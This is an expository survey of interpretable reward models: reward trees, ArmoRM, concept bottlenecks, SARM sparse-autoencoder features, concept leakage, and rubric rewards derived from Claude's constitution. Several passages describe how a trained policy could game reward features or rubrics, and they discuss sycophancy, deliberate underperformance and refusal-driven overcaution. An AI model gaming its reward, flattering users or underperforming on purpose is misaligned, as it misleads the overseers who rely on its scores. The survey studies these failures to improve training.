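*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) applied reward trees to simulated fast jets. Pilots recognise good handling but can't always explain it, so comparing two flights is easier for them than writing a formula. In one task, Chase, the policy has 20 seconds to follow a second jet that flies erratically, without dropping below a safe altitude. With help from aerospace engineers, the researchers chose 30 measurements for each second of flight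 as inputs, such as altitude, roll angle, thrust and the distance between the jets.

Training starts by fitting a total score to each flight with the Bradley-Terry formula, so that flights that win more comparisons score higher. It then spreads each total evenly over the seconds of the flight. A leaf's reward is the average of these per-second scores over all the seconds that fall in the leaf:

r = Σ ni (gi / Ti) / Σ ni

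Here gi is the total score of flight i, Ti is its length in seconds, and ni is the number of its seconds that meet the leaf's conditions. Suppose two 20-second flights have total scores of 20 and 5, or 1 and 0.25 per second. If the first spends three seconds in a leaf and the second spends one, the leaf's reward is (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.25)/4, or about 0.81.

The algorithm grows the tree by trying every measurement and threshold and adding the rule that leaves the fewest comparisons mispredicted. It then prunes the tree using Rudin's usual trade-off between errors and model size. After each flight, it collects more comparisons and grows the tree again, while the policy trains on the latest version of the reward.

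The comparisons in this experiment came from a formula instead of pilots. For Chase it was

reward = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × sight error + 5 × roll + 100 × [altitude < 50])

where the sight error is the angle between the jet's nose and the other jet, and the bracket equals 1 below an altitude of 50 and 0 otherwise. Using a formula makes the experiment less realistic, but it means that anyone can check the tree against the right answer.

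The best tree for Chase has 17 leaves. It includes the altitude limit of 50, and the policy optimized for its reward broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. The tree does not include the ideal distance of 20. Its lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so its distance rules treat 40, 20 and 2 alike. Even without knowing the true formula, a pilot reading the tree could notice that no distance rule discourages a collision.

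A reader can also trace a reward back to the comparisons behind it. The leaf for low altitude contains 30 seconds from four flights. In 49 comparisons, one flight had entered this leaf and the other its neighbour, and the flight that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf won every time. Another leaf looks like a mistake, because it rewards being more than 73 units away from the other jet. It contains a single second from the eighth-best of the 200 flights, and that second got a share of the flight's credit because the algorithm spreads credit evenly.

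In an earlier paper, *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) collected comparisons from 62 human participants on four simple tasks, and the resulting policies learned two of them well. On a third, driving a car to a goal, the policy sometimes drove straight ahead when the goal was behind it. The cause was visible in the tree, which correctly gave its highest reward for reaching the goal but also penalised leaving a narrow corridor and gave some reward for facing away from the goal. The car always started out facing right, and most of the successful drives in the data were to goals straight ahead, so staying in the corridor was correlated with success. This is the same kind of error as in the asthma example. The policy's behaviour had already shown that something was wrong, so reading the tree only helped to diagnose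 the fault.

Policies trained on the aircraft reward trees flew nearly as well as those trained on neural-network rewards. But the method needs measurements, and a chatbot's answer provides very few. A program can count the words in an answer or run the code in it, but no instrument measures how helpful the answer is.

### ArmoRM's 19 objectives

ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built from an 8-billion-parameter language model, estimates such qualities from text. It gives each response 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and the readability of code. A second, smaller network looks at the prompt and decides how much each score should count. The reward is

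R = g1(x) r1′ + g2(x) r2′ + … + g19(x) r19′

where x is the prompt, the r′ are the scores after a correction for length, and the weights g are never negative and add up to 1.

An invented example for the chest-pain question shows what a reader would see. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for correctness, and zero for everything else:

| Objective | Weight | Response A (call an ambulance) | Response B (wait an hour) |
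|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correctness | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Reward | | 0.87 | 0.53 |

The gap is 0.34, of which safety accounts for 0.30 and correctness for 0.04.

The scores come from eight datasets in which people or language models rated responses on particular qualities. Wang and colleagues froze an ordinary reward model that was already trained and fitted a linear layer to predict the ratings from its internal state. They then froze that layer too and trained the weighting network on roughly a million preference pairs. Safety can therefore get a high weight for a prompt that invites dangerous advice and a low weight for a mathematics question. Because the weights depend only on the prompt, the policy can't alter them by changing its answer, except in a long conversation, where its earlier answers become part of the prompt.

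Most of the 19 scores rise with length, so the reward would favour long answers even if the weight on verbosity were zero. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

ri′ = ri − λi × (verbosity score)

Each λ is chosen so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity on one large dataset. Named scores make this kind of repair possible. But it removes the correlation only on average and only for responses like those in that dataset, and a trained policy may write quite different ones. It also makes the weights harder to read, since each now includes a hidden penalty for length.

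Some of the objectives have names that barely explain why a response won. One is "overall score", another is "overall quality", and two more are the verdicts of particular judging systems. Two objectives are both called helpfulness, because Wang and colleagues kept similar ratings separate when they came from different raters. Lipton's warning about weights applies here, since the weight on one helpfulness score depends on what the other already covers.

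ArmoRM's weighting network is itself opaque, with three hidden layers of 1,024 units and about six million parameters. A reader can see the weights it assigns for any given prompt but not the rule that produced them, so nobody can tell by inspecting the network whether an unusual phrasing of a medical question would sharply reduce the weight on safety.

### Concept bottlenecks and the price of labels

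A concept bottleneck forces a prediction to pass through scores for concepts that people have named. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) built a reward model this way in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*. They describe ArmoRM as a similar attempt, but criticise its repeated concepts, its uneven labelling, and its lack of any test of the individual scores. They also object that its underlying network had already been trained on some of the same preference data.

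Their own model uses one list of ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward is again a weighted sum,

r = w1(x) c1 + w2(x) c2 + … + w10(x) c10

where c1 to c10 are the concept scores and the weights depend on the prompt. Unlike ArmoRM's, these weights can be negative. Each concept score also comes with a variance, so a reader can see how unsure the model is about a response's honesty as well as its estimate.

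Each pair of responses has one label for which response is better overall and a separate label for which is better on each concept. The model trains on both kinds of label at once, with equal emphasis. Labelling is the main expense. The dataset has 63,967 prompts, so even one pair per prompt would need about 640,000 concept labels.

Laguna and colleagues therefore let the model choose which labels to buy. The best rule they tried estimates how much a label would teach the model:

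information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The predictions come from several plausible versions of the model. Suppose one version gives a 90% probability that response A is more honest, and another gives a 90% probability that B is. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The gain from a label is the difference, 0.53 bits, because the label will show which version is wrong. If both versions give 50%, the gain is zero, since the question may be a toss-up. This explains why collecting labels wherever the model was most uncertain worked less well in the experiment.

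Choosing labels by information gain improved the concept scores faster than choosing them at random, but accuracy on overall preferences was about the same under every selection rule. A model can therefore predict preferences just as well when its concept scores are worse, and a developer who checked only preference accuracy would not notice.

### SARM, a sum of learned features

People had to list the concepts in advance for ArmoRM and for the concept bottleneck. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid this by extracting features from the language model and naming them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each has one meaning. Their reward model, SARM, places one halfway through a language model and discards all the later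 layers. Its reward is

r = w1 z1 + w2 z2 + … + wM zM

where zi is the activity of feature i at the end of the response and wi is a fixed weight. For the version built from an 8-billion-parameter model, M works out at 65,536. The autoencoder keeps only the 192 most active features and sets the rest to zero, so a reader who wants to account for a score has 192 products to look at. That is too many to work through by hand, but the largest few can go on a list.

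Zhang and colleagues first trained the autoencoder on about 50 million passages of web text. It learned to compress the language model's internal state into a few active features and then rebuild the state from them. They used the state at the end of each sentence because they reasoned that it reflects the meaning of the whole sentence better than the state at a word in the middle. They then froze the autoencoder and trained the weights, along with the layers of the language model below the autoencoder, on a standard set of 80,000 preference pairs, without needing anyone to rate responses for honesty or safety.

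To name the features, they collected the passages that activated each one and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe what the passages had in common. Here are some of the results:

| Feature | Name | Weight × 10,000 | A passage that activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 | Working out a molar mass |
| 5500 | General advice | +7.63 | Recommending one of two books |
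| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 | Warning against asking for sensitive information by email |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | A joke about three nationalities in a bar |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | Telling a hacker to delete the evidence |

The weights all have sensible signs and are the same for every prompt, so a reader can learn something about the model's general preferences. The feature names are less convincing. The passages for "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line that invites the user to ask further questions. If the feature responds to lines like that, a policy could earn a reward for ethics by ending every answer with an offer of help. One sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training does not guarantee that features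 will match human concepts.

They also tested whether someone could change the model's preferences by editing a weight. They found the feature most strongly associated with safe answers in one dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. They then rescored the responses in a second dataset. The scores of safe answers to safety-related prompts clearly rose, while the scores of everything else, including unsafe answers to the same prompts, barely moved. (They show this as a graph, without giving the size of the shift.)

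Part of this result follows from the formula, because raising a weight by d changes every score by exactly d × zi. The experiment therefore measures where the feature is active, which is in safe answers and seldom elsewhere. That is useful, but many safe answers to dangerous requests are refusals, so a feature that detected phrases like "I can't help with that" would pass the same test. Raising its weight would then train a policy to refuse more often, possibly even when the request is harmless, as with the policy that wouldn't discuss yogurt. To tell whether the feature detects safety or refusal, someone would have to test it on responses that wrongly refuse harmless questions and check that it stays inactive.

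Later work uses autoencoders in other ways. *SparseRM* (2025) selects a small number of features that separate good responses from bad ones and trains a reward on those. In a test of truthfulness, four of the top ten features had descriptions directly about judging whether a statement is correct, and the other six had a less obvious connection. *SteerRM* (2026) repairs a finished reward model without making it readable. It uses pairs of responses that differ only in format or style to find the features that react to the difference, then switches those features off when scoring.

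### Where the opacity goes

In each of these designs a person can follow the last step. What comes before it varies a great deal:

| Design | What a reader can follow | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tree | Every rule, threshold and reward | Nothing, if instruments measure the inputs |
| ArmoRM | A weighted sum of 19 scores | How the networks choose the scores and the weights |
| Concept bottleneck | A weighted sum of 10 scores | How the networks choose the scores and the weights |
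| SARM | A weighted sum of 192 active features | Why a feature is active, and what it means |

Only the reward tree is fully readable. The other three are partly interpretable, because a neural network with billions of parameters still scores how honest or harmful a response is. Fitting a tree to ArmoRM's 19 scores wouldn't make it fully readable, since those scores would be just as opaque.

Even though the individual scores remain opaque, splitting the reward into named scores makes errors easier to find. People can judge whether an answer deserves a high score for honesty, while nobody can judge whether a total of 3 is right. They can therefore check each score separately and trace a bad reward to the score that caused it. This benefit depends on each score measuring the quality it is named after.

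### How concept scores leak

A concept score can carry information unrelated to the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model that identifies birds. If a bird doesn't have a gray breast, a person would score that concept 0, but the model's score might be 0.2 because the breast is blue or the head is gray. The rest of the model can use that 0.2 as a hint about the species, although a reader would take it for slight evidence of a gray breast.

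The same thing could happen in a reward model. Suppose two answers are equally honest, but one flatters the user, and the people who labelled the preference pairs tended to like flattery. Training can reduce the model's errors on those pairs by raising the flattering answer's honesty score from 0.80 to 0.85. Someone reading the scores would think the model was rewarding honesty when it was rewarding flattery.

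Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the definition formally. If c is the true value of a concept, ĉ is the model's score for it and y is the final label, the score leaks when

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example, the true honesty of the two answers is equal and says nothing about which one people preferred, but the honesty scores do. A score can also leak information about another concept, as when the score for readability partly reflects length.

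The way a model is trained affects how easily this happens. Feng and colleagues note that the risk is particularly severe when the concept scores and the final prediction are trained together, as in Laguna and colleagues' reward model, because training then adjusts the scores directly to reduce errors in the final prediction. ArmoRM avoids this joint training by freezing its ratings before it learns the weights. But those ratings come from the internal state of a network that had already been trained on preferences, so they may reflect whatever preferences it had learned. SARM has a similar weakness. Its autoencoder is frozen, but the layers that feed it keep training on preferences, and they can learn to activate a feature whenever that helps predict those preferences. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer, the model's benchmark score fell by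 only about five points, so those layers can evidently pass information about preferences through features that no one trained to have a meaning.

Forcing every concept to be a plain yes or no, as many rubrics do, leaves less room for hints to leak through. It also discards real information, and models with yes-or-no concepts tend to be less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth keeping because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model with no concept for scales will have trouble recognising reptiles unless the information gets through some other way. He reports that with suitable training, a leaky model can stay accurate and still respond properly when someone corrects its concepts.

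This defence is stronger for a model that classifies animals than for a reward model. If a reward includes something that nobody has named, a policy can learn to exploit it while every named score looks normal. Removing the unnamed part is also risky, because a policy will neglect any quality that the reward leaves out. It may be better to keep the unnamed part as a separate term in the score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose output is an exact sum of three parts: known concepts, unknown concepts, and a remainder that training discourages the model from using. The same split in a reward model would at least show a reader how much of a score came from unnamed parts.

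### Labels written by another language model

Even a score that doesn't leak is only as good as the labels used to train the model. About 200 people in the United States rated the responses for five of ArmoRM's objectives, but GPT-4 supplied the ratings for five others. In Laguna and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o supplied every concept label, so an "honesty" score in such a model reflects what GPT-4o treats as honesty. The researchers then calculated the overall preferences from those same labels, which guaranteed that the ten concepts would be enough to explain the preferences. Real people might also care about originality or tone, and the experiment couldn't show how well the model would handle that.

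Naming a quality doesn't automatically make its labels more reliable. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 19 language-model judges on 87 attributes of responses. When each judge gave a single verdict, pairs of judges agreed 76.7% of the time on which response was better overall, and 76.5% of the time on separate attributes when both gave a definite verdict. Agreement rose to 81.0% on 20 attributes that judges could detect often and label consistently. Among stable verdicts, every pair of judges agreed more on attributes than on overall preference. Selecting concepts and labels carefully can therefore improve agreement, but two judges who agree may still both be wrong.

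Judges may also let their impression of one quality affect their scores for others, which psychologists call a halo effect. For example, a fluent answer might get extra credit for accuracy. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this on student essays as the correlation between scores for different traits after controlling for the essay's overall quality. On one set of essays, the correlation was 0.19 for the median LLM judge and 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, it was 0.37 for the median LLM judge and 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. Replacing language models with people would therefore not remove the effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows earlier work in recommending that a judge score one criterion at a time, which takes more computation but makes it harder for one impression to affect other scores.

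Research on images also provides evidence that a model's labels can differ substantially from experts' labels. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, trained concept bottlenecks on labels from models that process both images and text. The bottlenecks often made correct final predictions from poor concepts.

### Testing whether a name is right

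The simplest way to test a concept's score is to have people label that concept in new responses and compare their labels with the model's scores. Ordinary responses make this a weak test because good qualities tend to occur together. An honesty score should therefore be tested on answers that are flattering but false, or blunt but true.

Features that are named afterwards need to be tested on both whether the passages that activate them fit the name and whether passages that fit the name activate them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) divides the usual test into three steps: a language model describes the feature from passages that activate it, a second task checks whether the description predicts the feature's activity, and the results are averaged over many features. The second step is needed because a description can fit every passage that activated the feature and still be wrong. Zhang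 and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate only how consistent the activating passages were, which can't reveal ethical passages that fail to activate the "ethical considerations" feature. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) is suitably cautious. It calls one of its feature names "suggestive rather than definitive", because the feature also responds to common function words, and it doesn't claim that its named features cause good reasoning.

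Debole and colleagues propose a test for leakage that uses the concepts that ought to matter least. They train one simple classifier to predict the final label from the true values of those concepts, and another to predict it from the model's scores for them. If the scores predict the label much better than the true values do, they must contain extra information. A developer could apply this test to a reward model by checking whether its readability scores predict preferences much better than people's own readability ratings do.

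Accuracy alone won't reveal leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage. A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model is readable either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored almost zero for leakage, but only because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the label from the image.

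An intervention test can catch a model that bypasses its concepts. The tester replaces a concept score with the correct value and checks whether the final prediction changes as an expert would expect. Nadaf's version for ordinary reward models adds a concept's direction to the internal state at six strengths, from −2 to 2, and records how the reward changes. In a weighted sum like ArmoRM's, the effect of changing a score is known in advance, so changing the text is a more informative test. If an editor makes an answer less honest without changing its length, tone or clarity, the honesty score should fall and the other scores should stay roughly the same.

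## Can written criteria serve as the reward model?

ArmoRM and the concept bottleneck compute their named scores inside a trained network, while a rubric's criteria are plain text. Developers can therefore change a rubric's criteria or their weights without collecting new preference pairs.

### Scoring a checklist

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give desired criteria positive weights and undesired ones negative weights, and calculate the reward as

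R = [Σ wk gk + Σ |wk| (1 − gk)] / Σ |wk|

Here wk is the weight of criterion k, and gk is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum runs over the desired criteria, the second over the undesired ones, and the third over all of them. Suppose a rubric has two desired criteria with weights 5 and 3 and an undesired one with weight −2. A response that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the third scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

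Plesner and colleagues' formula subtracts points for undesired criteria and divides by the sum of the positive weights, which would give this response 5/8, or 0.625. For any one prompt, each formula is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, so they always rank the responses in the same order. An empty reply gets 0.2 from the first formula, because it avoids the undesired criterion, and 0 from the second. The shift makes no difference to an optimiser like the one Mahmoud and colleagues use, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

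### From principles to prompt-specific rubrics

Shan and Shao trace the idea to constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a fixed list of written principles guides an AI's feedback on every response. They describe a constitution as the criteria that apply before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric as the criteria for a particular prompt.

OpenAI used narrower rules in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote rules such as "refusals should not be judgmental" and had a language model grade responses against them, because human labellers without precise instructions had tended to make models overcautious or preachy. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the model trained with these rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

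*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave every prompt its own rubric. A language model read a reference answer to each medical or scientific question and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers weighted these categories 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows results on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

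| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, with no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

GPT-4o-mini also judged the test responses, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge scores highly. On a multiple-choice science test, which depends much less on a judge, the relative gain over the rating without a rubric was up to 7%. Using one fixed list of generic criteria for all prompts did worse, because it missed criteria specific to each question.

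For the three rubric scores in the table, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating, which worked somewhat better than adding up the weights. But this method loses the readable formula, which lets a reader find and correct problems in the weights. In the researchers' own weights, for example, three optional criteria count as much as one pitfall (3 × 0.3 = 0.9), so a response could make up for a piece of misinformation with three minor virtues. A judge could make the same trade within a single rating, and nobody would be able to see it.

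By 2026, rubrics were part of ordinary training at DeepSeek and NVIDIA. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents about how their models should behave. But Gaebler, Isley and colleagues point out that even detailed principles leave a lot of room to decide exactly what training rewards and how it balances competing aims. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), they tried to turn one of these documents into a reward that puts a number on every behaviour.

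### Claude's constitution in 329 items

Gaebler and colleagues started from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.7 divide it into sections and write rubric items for each section. Each item has a definition, a passage from the constitution, notes for the grader and a scale with every level described. For example, one item concerns users who make clever arguments for crossing an absolute limit. A response scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it makes a verbal concession ("just this once"), and 2 if it crosses the limit or comes close.

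The researchers then revised the items over several rounds, mostly to make each one measure a single behaviour. They split an item on political balance into two, one for how well a response argues the liberal side and one for the conservative side, because a single scale couldn't distinguish a response that argued both from one that argued neither. They also made overly harsh and overly soft feedback separate items, so that a higher score always means more of the same behaviour. They dropped behaviours that a grader can't detect in a single response, including deliberate underperformance, so the reward doesn't cover this fairly serious kind of misbehaviour.

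The finished rubric has 329 items, about 60% of them on avoiding harm and being helpful. Many describe situations that never came up in the experiments, so the researchers used 89. They kept an item if its scores in at least one of four test settings varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no item that is scored "yes" 10% of the time. They also kept any item whose weight they planned to change.

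Sycophancy needed a different kind of grading, because a response that agrees with the user may be sycophantic, or the user may be right. The grader therefore removes the user's opinion from the prompt, has the model answer again, and scores how much the model's judgment changed. The item for discrimination works the same way, with details such as the person's gender removed.

The reward is a weighted sum of the 89 scores. To find starting weights, Gaebler and colleagues gave a language model the full constitution and several candidate responses, and had it pick the best, then the best of the rest, and so on. They fitted the weights to about 800 such rankings with the formula

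P(i is picked next) = exp(ri) / Σ exp(rj)

where ri is the reward of response i and the sum covers the candidates still in play. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first comes top with a probability of 0.67, and the second then beats the third with a probability of 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49.

They did this separately for the open models Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model graded the candidate responses, ranked them and then trained on the ones with the highest reward. No person labelled anything, so the starting weights reflect how a mid-sized language model interprets Claude's constitution, which may differ from what Anthropic meant.

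### Changing one weight at a time

The experiments test whether changing a weight changes the trained model's behaviour in the expected way. It might not, because the policy could satisfy the new weight through some correlated behaviour, or other items could cancel out the change.

For political lean, the adjusted reward was

r′ = r + (β/2) × σ × (conservative argument score − liberal argument score)

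where r is the original reward and σ is its standard deviation over the political responses. Gaebler and colleagues chose the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, fine-tuned the model on these, and repeated the process for different values of β with everything else fixed. They used questions on 18 political topics for fitting and training, and held back seven more, including abortion and guns.

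As β rose, all three models gave more conservative answers, including on the held-back topics. The range of answers was about as wide as that across a collection of existing open and commercial models. Gemma and Qwen matched or exceeded that collection's range at both ends.

A second set of experiments raised the weights on four helpfulness items, using prompts for which the more helpful of two existing responses was also the less safe one. The trained models became both more helpful and more harmful, which was probably unavoidable given how the prompts were chosen. Adjusting the weights let developers choose a balance between helpfulness and safety without collecting new preference labels for each setting, but it did not remove the trade-off.

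The side effects were small. Changing the political weight hardly affected harmfulness. Raising the helpfulness weight made some models more liberal, most clearly Gemma when the researchers had pushed it hard toward conservative views. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable across settings, although some fine-tuned models scored below the originals.

This is good evidence that weights on named behaviours can work as controls, but the training put little optimization pressure on the reward. It used the reward only to pick one of two to nine ready-made candidates per prompt, which the model then imitated. Gaebler and colleagues say their method leaves open how such a reward would behave under the stronger pressure of reinforcement learning.

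### A positive weight on sycophancy

One of the fitted weights had the wrong sign. Gemma's reward gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. (Qwen's weight was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative.) An ordinary reward model would have hidden the same preference, but here the error was visible because the weight appeared next to the name of the behaviour.

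Lipton's warning about weights applies to this number too. With 89 overlapping items and about 800 rankings, a positive weight on sycophancy might partly offset a weight on something else, such as warmth. Penalising sycophancy provides stronger evidence. The researchers asked models to rate the same text out of five, once after the user had said they liked it and once after the user had said they disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The models had trained on poems and mathematical solutions, but the difference also fell for arguments, which weren't in the training data.

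The researchers also penalised a second item, for responses that shift away from the user's opinion. Without it, the reward might have encouraged models to disagree for the sake of it. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained even under the heaviest penalty. Gaebler and colleagues attributed this partly to grading errors, since a sycophantic response that is mistakenly given a low sycophancy score benefits from the penalty.

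They also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. Doctors imposed a similar rule on the seizure score, but here the developers did not have to suspect a particular error in advance. The constitution classes nearly every item as desirable or undesirable, so they could rule out reversed weights for all those items at once. The results were similar to the unconstrained version's.

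### How a restricted set of features blocks bias

The second bias experiment tested a prejudice that the rubric could not express. Models had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women and one where at most 10% are. Gaebler and colleagues took preference pairs of these recommendations and switched a growing share of the labels to favour the job that matched the stereotype for the person's gender. They fitted both rubric rewards and five neural reward models to the altered labels, then trained policies on the responses that each reward selected.

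Under the neural reward models, the share of stereotyped recommendations rose substantially with the share of altered labels. It also rose when the policies recommended films, a task not used in training. The share of stereotyped recommendations changed little under the rubric rewards.

The rubric's discrimination item measures how much a recommendation changes when the person's gender is hidden, but not whom the change favours. Suppose the model recommends nursing when gender is hidden. With stereotyped labels, the preferred answer is nursing for a woman, which scores 0 for discrimination, and a different job for a man, which scores high. No single weight on the item can fit both labels, because the same stereotype leads to a low-scoring answer in one case and a high-scoring answer in the other.

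The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers fitted the rubric reward to 200 altered pairs plus the unaltered rankings from the other experiments, but fine-tuned the neural models on 400 altered pairs alone. The unaltered rankings probably helped keep the rubric's weights stable.

A study of university admissions explains the effect more exactly. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 applications to a master's program, treated the admissions officers' scores (from 4 to 20) as correct, and added a known bias. On average, they raised men's scores by b points and lowered women's by b. They then trained models on the altered scores and measured each model's bias as the change in its prediction when someone rewrote an application to present a woman as a man. For an ideal model, they proved that

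bias = baseline + 2b × (change in the apparent probability that the applicant is male)

where the baseline is the bias that the model would have if it had trained on the original scores, and the apparent probability is the best guess anyone could make from the model's input features.

Many models take in text as an embedding, a long list of numbers from a neural network. For these models, the rewriting changed the apparent probability by 91 percentage points. If b is 1, the second term is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.91, or about 1.8 points on the admissions scale. The second term is zero if rewriting an application leaves its features unchanged, no matter how biased the labels are.

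Rubric embeddings come close to using written criteria as the reward model. Isley and colleagues replaced the unlabeled numbers in ordinary embeddings with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendation letters. Models that used these measures showed virtually no bias at any value of b. With ordinary embeddings and b at 2.5, hardly any women were among the top 20% of applicants. Removing names, pronouns and similar clues from the applications worked less well, because a model could still predict gender from the ordinary embeddings with an AUC of 0.81.

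The models with ordinary embeddings were more accurate than the rubric models at predicting the biased scores, but less accurate at predicting the original scores. A developer who picks the reward model with the highest accuracy on held-out preference labels may therefore be picking the one that best learned the bias in those labels.

The rubric reward is also less vulnerable to leakage than the concept bottleneck. Gaebler and colleagues fitted preferences only after the grader had produced its scores, so a biased label could affect only the 89 weights.

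The protection fails in several ways. Biased labels can still distort the weight on a legitimate criterion. If women do more public service, labels biased against women will lower the weight on public service, and the model will then mark down anyone who has done it. If the rubric is incomplete, other features start to stand in for the missing criteria. Isley and colleagues suspect this is why the ordinary embeddings had a baseline of −0.67, a bias against men that appeared even with the original scores. The grader can also add its own bias, for example if it scores the same letter lower when the name on it is a woman's. And if the rubric includes an item for a bias itself, such as sycophancy, nothing blocks that bias unless someone reads the item's weight and corrects it.

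### What rubrics tend to leave out

It is easier to list what a good medical answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Only 8.6% went to checking that a claim was true or that something undesirable was absent. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics did better, with 22.5% of the weight on such checks.

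A reader can find this imbalance by counting the criteria, and can add ones that penalise errors and padding. But no list will cover everything, and policies learn to exploit the gaps. A larger rubric helps only if its items apply to the prompt. Gaebler and colleagues used 329 items to get broad coverage, but still warn that any behaviour they left out can't be directly controlled and could become a way to raise the reward.

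### How often judges are wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. "Wrongly credited" is the share of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a criterion and the majority rejected it.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
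|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

All four judges made more errors by giving credit than by withholding it, and reward hacking exploits undeserved credit. Errors also add up over a rubric. If a judge agrees with the majority on 92.1% of criteria and its errors are independent, it would get all ten criteria of a rubric right only 44% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, which agrees on 82.9%, would do so only 15% of the time.

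Model judges agree with people less often than they agree with each other. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three inexpensive language models from 2026 matched the human verdict on 70% to 80% of HealthBench criteria. Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels, but the judges also tended to make the same errors. On the criteria where Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. The same vendors' more expensive models repeated the mistakes too. A second judge is therefore a poor check on the first, and the high agreement in the table may partly reflect errors that all the models share.

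### Are a judge's stated reasons its real ones?

Most judges write a short explanation for each verdict. The explanation would make the judge less opaque if it described what caused the verdict, but like other post-hoc explanations, it may not describe the cause faithfully.

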